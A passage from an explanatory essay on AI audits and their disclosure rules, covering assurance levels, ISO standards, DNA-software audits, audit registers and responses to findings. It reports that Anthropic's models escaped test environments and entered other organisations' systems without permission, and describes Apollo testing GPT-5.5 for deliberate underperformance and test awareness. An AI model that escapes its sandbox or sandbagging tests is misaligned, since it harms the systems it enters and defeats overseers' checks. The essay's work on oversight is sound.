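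An auditor hired on 31 December may have no finished internal standards to work from until 31 January, the deadline for the board's first review. Unless the auditor started earlier, the board will probably have little outside evidence to consider in that review. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise for months just by having an auditor under contract.

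No one can enforce the promise either. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Public attention gives the signatories some reason to comply, and they are easier to watch because they are six named companies with a fixed date. But outsiders will find it much easier to check whether a company has hired someone than whether that person can do the job.

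### What a management-system certificate covers

When a law or accord doesn't specify what an audit must cover, auditors often turn to standards. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside body can audit the organisation against the standard and issue a certificate, which usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

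An organisation seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification decides which of its activities the certificate covers. It also chooses from a list of controls in the standard and must justify any it leaves out. The certifier can then establish, for example, that the organisation assesses risks before each release, keeps records and corrects the problems it finds. The standard doesn't specify how often a hiring tool may make mistakes or what an agent must never do, so a certified company can still sell a bad model.

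A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the certifiers, including what they must know about AI and how they plan their audits. It addresses some of Desai's worries about unqualified auditors, but what they certify is still procedures.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, Desai's firm, had certified it against ISO/IEC 42001. Mascellino reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The certificate never covered how the models would behave, so the incidents don't prove that it was wrong, but they show how little a customer could have inferred from it about that risk.

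Some newer schemes also test how AI systems behave. Desai describes one offered jointly by the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI insurance company. It combines quarterly technical tests of AI agents with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as security. Quarterly tests would catch many changes that a yearly audit misses, but they would be too infrequent for a model that changes within weeks.

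### Four levels of assurance

Readers may not be able to tell from a certificate or an audit report how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of advanced AI companies always state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level shows how much confidence the audit's conclusion deserves. Higher levels require more time, more access and less reliance on the company's own claims.

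| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and a little internal information | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Adds some access to model internals, samples of training and test records, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
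| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Adds full access to all models, and to any process or decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself, and tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Adds tamper-evident records, hardware tests and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that people in some other fields wouldn't call this an audit. An AAL-1 audit also provides little information about anything the company does apart from the system tested.

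At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, compares written policies with what staff say they do, and checks that the audited model is the one customers are using. These checks can detect carelessness and some selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

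Under AAL-3, the audit becomes permanent oversight. The lead auditor stays for years, watches major decisions as the company makes them, and is paid by someone other than the company. The auditor can use records of computing power to confirm that the company has done no large undisclosed training runs. Someone who believes the company would cheat at every opportunity still shouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

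AAL-4 borrows from arms control and could be used, for example, to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several teams with no shared dependencies would work separately, inspect data centres without warning and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power.

Each higher level is also meant to rule out more abstraction errors, in which an auditor judges the whole from one part. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds. An auditor may examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier internal model. The settings may change after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. And a company may protect its product well but store the model's weights carelessly. Most of these errors are still possible in an AAL-1 audit.

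In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment, and called both dates uncertain. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would gain from more demand for audits. But they also criticise current assessments, rating the best of them at AAL-1.

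Assessments don't always fit one level. METR's assessment at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length and staff interviews, but AAL-1 in relying on the company's own measurements. Each level combines an audit's breadth and depth in one number, so an unusual audit also needs a description.

The White House accord leaves a lot open. Based on the cost estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain, a signatory could apparently satisfy it with a few weeks' work or with work costing several million dollars a year. But Desai warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers.

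Brundage and colleagues also want a rule that if a company denies access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by hiding the worst evidence.

### A standard that audits can meet while missing its aim

Audits can be poor even when they follow a detailed standard. Forensic DNA software is a good test case because crime laboratories already use a formal standard to check it, and courts rely on that standard. In March 2025, the makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had featured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

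These programs express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to it ÷ probability if an unknown person did instead

A ratio of a million means that the evidence is a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. But the ratio also depends on an analyst's judgement, especially an estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample.

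The standard, ASB 018, dates from 2020. Jin and colleagues worked out what its writers wanted audits to achieve and compared this with the five compliant reports. The audits fell short of those aims at every stage, from choosing the scope to reporting the results. The standard's writers intended audits to test the whole system, including the people who use it, but the audits mostly measured the software. The reports were meant to be ones outsiders could evaluate, but they left out details needed to check their claims. The laboratories also avoided describing errors as failures, which helps explain why none of them based limits on failures.

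Jin and colleagues attribute much of this to the standard's wording. ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing. It leaves some important terms undefined. It also treats the parts of an audit separately, so a laboratory can run tests and set limits on use without basing the limits on the tests.

In *United States v. Anderson*, the judge still counted one program's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results. A judge who sees that an audit met a recognised standard may reasonably assume that the audit achieved the standard's purpose.

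The study covers only five reports, too few to show how common the problem is, and a laboratory may have done more testing than it published. The finding that all five complied also rests on the researchers' own reading of the standard. But the criticism of ASB 018 holds as long as that reading is reasonable, because a laboratory could rely on it too. New York's audits of hiring tools had a similar weakness, because even auditors who scored applicants at random could claim to have followed the rules.

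### Should a public board write the standards?

Jin and colleagues recommend more precise standards that specify who must do what and set a minimum amount of testing. They also want people other than auditors and their clients to help write these standards, since a standard designed to suit its users' existing habits may simply legitimize them.

Precision has a cost in a field that changes as quickly as AI. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that fixed standards are not only insufficient but actively harmful, because they multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. They give four reasons why a standard written before a system exists is likely to fail:

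- Products change quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new model and gained the ability to interpret and generate images.
- Larger models can develop abilities that their makers didn't predict. Once image generators could write legible text inside pictures, auditors had to test them for biased language as well.
- People find new uses. In early 2023 a program called AutoGPT linked many runs of a language model to carry out long tasks, a use that earlier audits hadn't tested for.
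- Other technology advances. A model that poses no biological risk today might pose one when better tools for designing organisms become available.

One proposal is for a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards and methods. Besides finished models, it would examine how companies develop AI and whether their staff take safety seriously, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. People harmed by AI systems would have a say alongside developers and auditors. There is precedent in financial reporting, where boards already write accounting rules.

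The examples are better evidence that standards need frequent revision than that writing them does harm. An outdated test for biased language is still useful for finding it. The test becomes harmful when a company presents a pass as evidence about risks the test's writers never considered, or when a law keeps requiring the test after better ones exist.

The DNA case also shows that a standards board can still write a weak standard. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences set up the board that wrote ASB 018 in 2015, and the board had to follow national rules on openness, balance and consensus. The standard's wording still let laboratories comply without doing what the board wanted. Consensus may encourage vague verbs, because people who disagree about how much testing to require can all accept a duty to "consider" it. Manheim and colleagues recognise that industries can capture the bodies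 that write their rules, and cite pharmaceuticals as a warning.

A board would therefore need someone to check what its standards achieve in practice. Like Raji and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues want an oversight board for auditors, and they add that the government should approve its standards. Such a board could inspect finished audits. If it found, as Jin and colleagues did, that compliant reports were not serving their purpose, it could change the standards' wording.

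Leaving all the detail to a standards body can cause delays. The EU did this in the AI Act, and when the standards came late, the duties that depended on them slipped by more than a year. A legislature can avoid some of this delay by writing into law the rules that don't depend on any particular test, such as who chooses the auditor, what access the company must give and what happens after a bad result. The Digital Services Act already has rules of this kind. Lawmakers can leave the tests to the standards body, because the best test for a dangerous ability may be different next year. If they wrote today's benchmarks into law, companies could soon train their models to pass them, and changing the tests would take another vote.

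In the United States, companies may set standards for advanced models before the government does. Under the accord, the six signatories are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may later become law. Trump also said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he didn't say who would be on it.

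## Which disclosure rules make a partial audit harder to misuse?

A public standards board or a new law may take years, but auditors and companies can already make a narrow result harder to oversell, largely through what they agree to publish. HireVue could call its audited case "representative" partly because readers had to accept a legal agreement before they saw ORCAA's warning. Pymetrics could advertise an independent audit without mentioning its limits because nothing required it to.

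### A scope statement that stays with the result

The cheapest safeguard is a short statement of what the auditor did and did not test, which the company must include wherever it mentions the audit. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to describe the context of use in enough detail for readers to judge how far the results apply elsewhere. For an invented tool that ranks job applicants, the statement might read:

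> In October 2026 Alder Audit tested Sortwell 5.1 on 6,200 real applications for warehouse jobs at one employer. It compared shortlisting rates by sex and, separately, by ethnicity. The lowest impact ratio was 0.86. Alder tested nothing else, so the audit does not cover age or disability, other jobs or employers, the video-interview module, whether shortlisted people do the job well, or how recruiters use the ranking. The vendor paid for the audit, refused access to the training data and cut nothing from the report. This result expires on 31 October 2027, or as soon as the model, the cut-off or the type of job changes.

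| Misreading | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| "Sortwell is free of bias." | Alder compared only sex and ethnicity |
| "The audit covers the version we just bought." | The version number, and the lapse when the model changes |
| "It will treat applicants for our sales jobs fairly too." | Alder tested warehouse jobs at one employer |
| "Sortwell finds good workers." | Alder did not test this |
| "Our hiring is fair because we use Sortwell." | Alder did not examine what recruiters do with the ranking |
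| "The auditor saw everything." | The vendor refused access to the training data |

The sentence "Alder tested nothing else" matters more than the list after it, because an auditor can list only the gaps that come to mind, and a reader might assume that anything missing from the list had passed. Still, many readers will overlook the word "separately", which means that nobody checked the results for combined groups such as Black women. The statement also can't show whether Alder did the work well.

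### What published reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller template. An audit card states who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card can be a separate document or part of an existing report.

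The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside bodies. Each item got 2 points for full reporting, 1 for minimal reporting and 0 for none. The scores measured openness, not quality, so a report with no outside review could get full marks for that item if it disclosed this and explained why.

Of the six topics, the reports scored highest on what the evaluators had tested, averaging 1.25. They averaged 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only 7 of the 20 described the evaluators' access, computing power or time. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly about people hired to do the same tasks as the model for comparison. None stated what would make its results out of date.

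Eighteen reports acknowledged limitations, but usually in general terms. Practice also varied within a single company, with average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. The scores are coarse, and the sample is small, includes developers' reports on their own models, and ends in February 2025. Still, most of the missing items are ones a reader would need to spot a weak audit.

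### The auditor's working conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers several of those items. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025 and describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to the standard.

SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, says that under AEF-1 it reports which versions and settings it tested, how long it had, and whether its access was too limited to judge any relevant risk. It also reports whether the developer paid. The developer sees the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds anything, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

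Requiring audit reports to state how much time the evaluators had makes it harder for a company to present a hurried test as a thorough one. Suppose two evaluators both report that they found no way past a model's safeguards. If one had two days and the other had twenty, the second result deserves more weight, but readers can give it more only if both reports mention the time. A list of refused requests would also show what the evaluators thought they needed, which a description of granted access can't. Transluce has promised to publish such a list for its work at OpenAI.

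An accurate checklist can also mislead. AEF-1 asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that METR answered "No" for its assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but the checklist answer alone would not have revealed them. Another METR report covered OpenAI, and its checklist did not mention that a contributor had recently left OpenAI. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar period.

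AEF-1 also bars the audited company from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire's work.

Payment for an evaluation is disclosed only if someone asks about it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 public reports on their models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations internally and funded some of the outside evaluators they cited. The study could count only disclosed funding.

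### Testing a stated claim

A vague conclusion is easier to exaggerate than the answer to a precise question. In a claim-based assessment, the developer first states its claims about a system's safety, and the assessor then tests them. Apollo Research based its plan for embedded assessments on this approach, with its four claims about whether a model subverts its developers' control. The UK AI Security Institute recommends a similar first step for testing safeguards. An assessor can test a requirement that safeguards prevent users from launching cyberattacks with a model, especially if the developer specifies which kinds of attacker it has in mind, but a policy that only forbids such attacks leaves little to test.

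The assessor can then mark each claim as supported, contradicted or untested. If Apollo could check only one of its four claims at OpenAI, its report would list the other three as untested, and OpenAI would find it hard to advertise that as a clean result.

OpenAI also wants reports to state the claim and the checks on its validity. In its example, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. A report that left out this check would suggest that GPT-5.5 doesn't hide its abilities, when the evidence supports only the claim that it didn't hide them in a test it often recognised.

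This method is weak when the developer chooses the claims, because the developer can choose easy ones or leave out a risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm" evaluations or claims about safety. Assessors must also be free to refute claims, and someone other than the developer should be able to add them.

### Correcting a misleading quotation

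An auditor's contract can require the company to get the auditor's approval before quoting the report, and let the auditor publish a correction if the company quotes it without approval. With such a clause, ORCAA could have objected when HireVue replaced "The assessments" with "[HireVue] assessments". Under a stronger rule in American securities law, a company that uses its auditor's report in the registration documents for a share offering must file the auditor's written consent.

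Auditors can also publish their own account. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio releases a separate report or statement beside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It lists this practice among its additions to AEF-1. Apollo Research's *Our norms* rules out accepting work that would lead to its research being misrepresented.

Some misleading claims will still escape correction. The auditor may never see a private sales pitch, such as the one in which journalists found Clearview's accuracy test. An auditor who hopes for another contract may not want to contradict a client in public. A correction may reach fewer people than the advertisement did, so the right to correct works better if the company must link to the correction wherever it uses the quotation.

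### When the public version has gaps

If a company removes part of a report before publishing it, a regulator or board that receives the full version can still act on it. The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms cut confidential information from their published audits, but they must send regulators the complete reports and explain the cuts. At OpenAI, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. The committee is closer to the company than a regulator is and has no public duty to act.

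The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have direct and unfiltered contact with boards. It also wants redactions to be time-limited and to protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. A time limit suits AI because a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years. But lifting a redaction later wouldn't help people who had to decide in the meantime whether to trust the model. Even a full report protects nobody if the regulator that receives it lacks the staff to read it, which was a risk in New York's enforcement of its hiring law.

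### An expiry date

An expiry date stops a company from advertising an old result for a new product. Staufer and colleagues suggest that reports also name the changes that would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial further training, new components or a new setting. The Sortwell statement includes an expiry date because the applicants may change even if the software doesn't, and a list of such changes because the vendor may update the software the following week.

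Usually only the vendor knows when the model has changed. It can decide that an update is too small to count, or leave the old audit statement on its website. Buyers could more easily check whether an audit still applies if the auditor kept a web page showing which version it covers, and if the vendor had to report each release to the auditor. After each release, the auditor could repeat a fixed sample of tests and do a new audit only if the results had changed.

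### A register of audits begun

None of these rules helps if the company never publishes the audit. Suppose a flawed tool gets a clean result from one audit in five, because samples and methods vary. A vendor that quietly commissions five independent audits has a

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

chance of getting at least one clean result, and it can publish that one truthfully.

Medicine has had this problem with selective reporting of drug trials. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the 74 trials that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the other 36, journals never published 22, published 11 in a form that made the result look positive, and published only 3 in a way that matched the regulator's view. A doctor who read only the journals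 would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the regulator considered only 51% positive.

A public register of AI audits would work like a register of clinical trials. Before starting, the auditor would enter the system, scope, criteria and expected end date, and later add the outcome or the reason for stopping. Outsiders could then see if an audit never reported an outcome or if its criteria changed partway through. With a register, they would have been able to see that Anthropic had dropped METR's planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing power, even if no one had mentioned it.

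Companies could get around a register by running unofficial practice audits and registering only the audits they expect to pass. Some practice is useful because it lets a company fix faults early, but registration needs a penalty for companies that skip it. Regulators or large buyers could refuse unregistered audits, just as leading medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish trials that weren't registered in advance.

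### Do findings change anything?

Publishing an audit honestly may still have no effect on the audited system. Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 reports on advanced models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

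The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the developer had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

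Companies may have fixed some of the faults in this 86%, because a quiet fix, or one announced without crediting the evaluator, would count as no response. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened, which is a problem for customers who want to know whether a published fault still exists. The researchers also had to judge what was proportionate, and Casper has long argued for stronger outside scrutiny of AI companies.

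Governments responded only slightly more often. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the results of companies' own tests won't much affect safeguards or release decisions either.

Requiring companies to respond to audit findings would at least distinguish problems they fixed without announcing it from problems they didn't fix. A company would have to answer each finding by a deadline, and either describe a fix or explain why it won't make one. When the US National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for refusing. Platforms in the EU have a month to answer their auditors.

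Companies could meet this duty with bland promises, so someone also has to check the fixes. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up.

### Protecting people who test without permission

A company can't shape the scope of a test it didn't commission, so independent researchers are a useful check on partial audits. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI accountability through better third party evaluations* describes a keynote by Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, who criticised the usual practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." But independent researchers who test a product may break its terms of service.

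American law gives outside auditors some protection. In 2020 a federal court held that researchers who planned to test job websites for discrimination with fake profiles would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Neither stops a company from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of contract, and the 2022 policy covers research on security flaws, not bias.

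In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or suspend people who do good-faith safety research under agreed rules. Companies reasonably fear that attackers would pose as researchers. To guard against this, the rules could require people to report dangerous flaws privately first and leave other users' data alone, and an outside body could settle disputes about good faith. The AI Evaluator Forum wants similar protection for evaluators inside companies, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

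People subject to a system often know of faults that researchers and companies would not think to test for. In the invented benefits case, claimants with a second nationality might have noticed that the agency kept investigating their neighbours, and asked the auditor to compare error rates. An auditor could invite such proposals before fixing the scope, then publish each one with the reason for accepting or rejecting it. The reasons would matter because a government can consult people and still overrule them, as Amsterdam did with welfare recipients. Companies would also submit proposals, and industry lobbying over New York's draft rules helped to keep age and disability out of the required calculation. Affected people may therefore need a separate channel, and possibly a fixed share of the tests.

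### Security, secrets, cost and unread reports

Some details are dangerous to publish. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause biological harm, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. They conclude that transparency alone can't justify trust in advanced AI, and that experts must check the hidden evidence. These concerns justify keeping methods and raw results private, but an audit's scope and limits can usually still be published. Readers can learn that an evaluator spent ten days on one version, and that the company refused two requests, without learning how to make a weapon. In rare cases, where naming an exclusion might show attackers where to look, the public statement could mention that a confidential list of further exclusions exists.

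Auditors also have good reason to keep some tests secret from the developer. SecureBio shares one set of tasks with nobody and compares a model's scores on that set with its scores on the other tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have learned their answers. If SecureBio published every task, it would lose this check.

Trade secrets justify removing a passage from a report, but not hiding the removal. The report can state that the company removed details of its training method and that the conclusion depends heavily on them. METR did roughly this at Anthropic, though it said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

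A fairer objection to the longer templates is the work they require. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that audit cards take time from auditors who already have too little, and that small organisations may struggle most. The Sortwell statement would add little work, because Alder has to know all the facts in it anyway. Rules could require a short statement for every audit and a full card only where mistakes could do serious harm.

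The objection that nobody reads disclosures is partly right. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and read them at a high level, so other evaluators use them more. Disclosure can also make biased advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high exaggerated more if they had to disclose that incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosing who paid for an audit therefore doesn't replace changing who pays.

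A disclosure can work even if few people read it. A few researchers read New York's hiring audits closely enough to find random scores and repeated figures, and anyone who reads ORCAA's report can check HireVue's press release against it. A rejected applicant is unlikely to open a report of any length, so the rule most likely to help them is one that puts the scope statement directly beside the words "independently audited".
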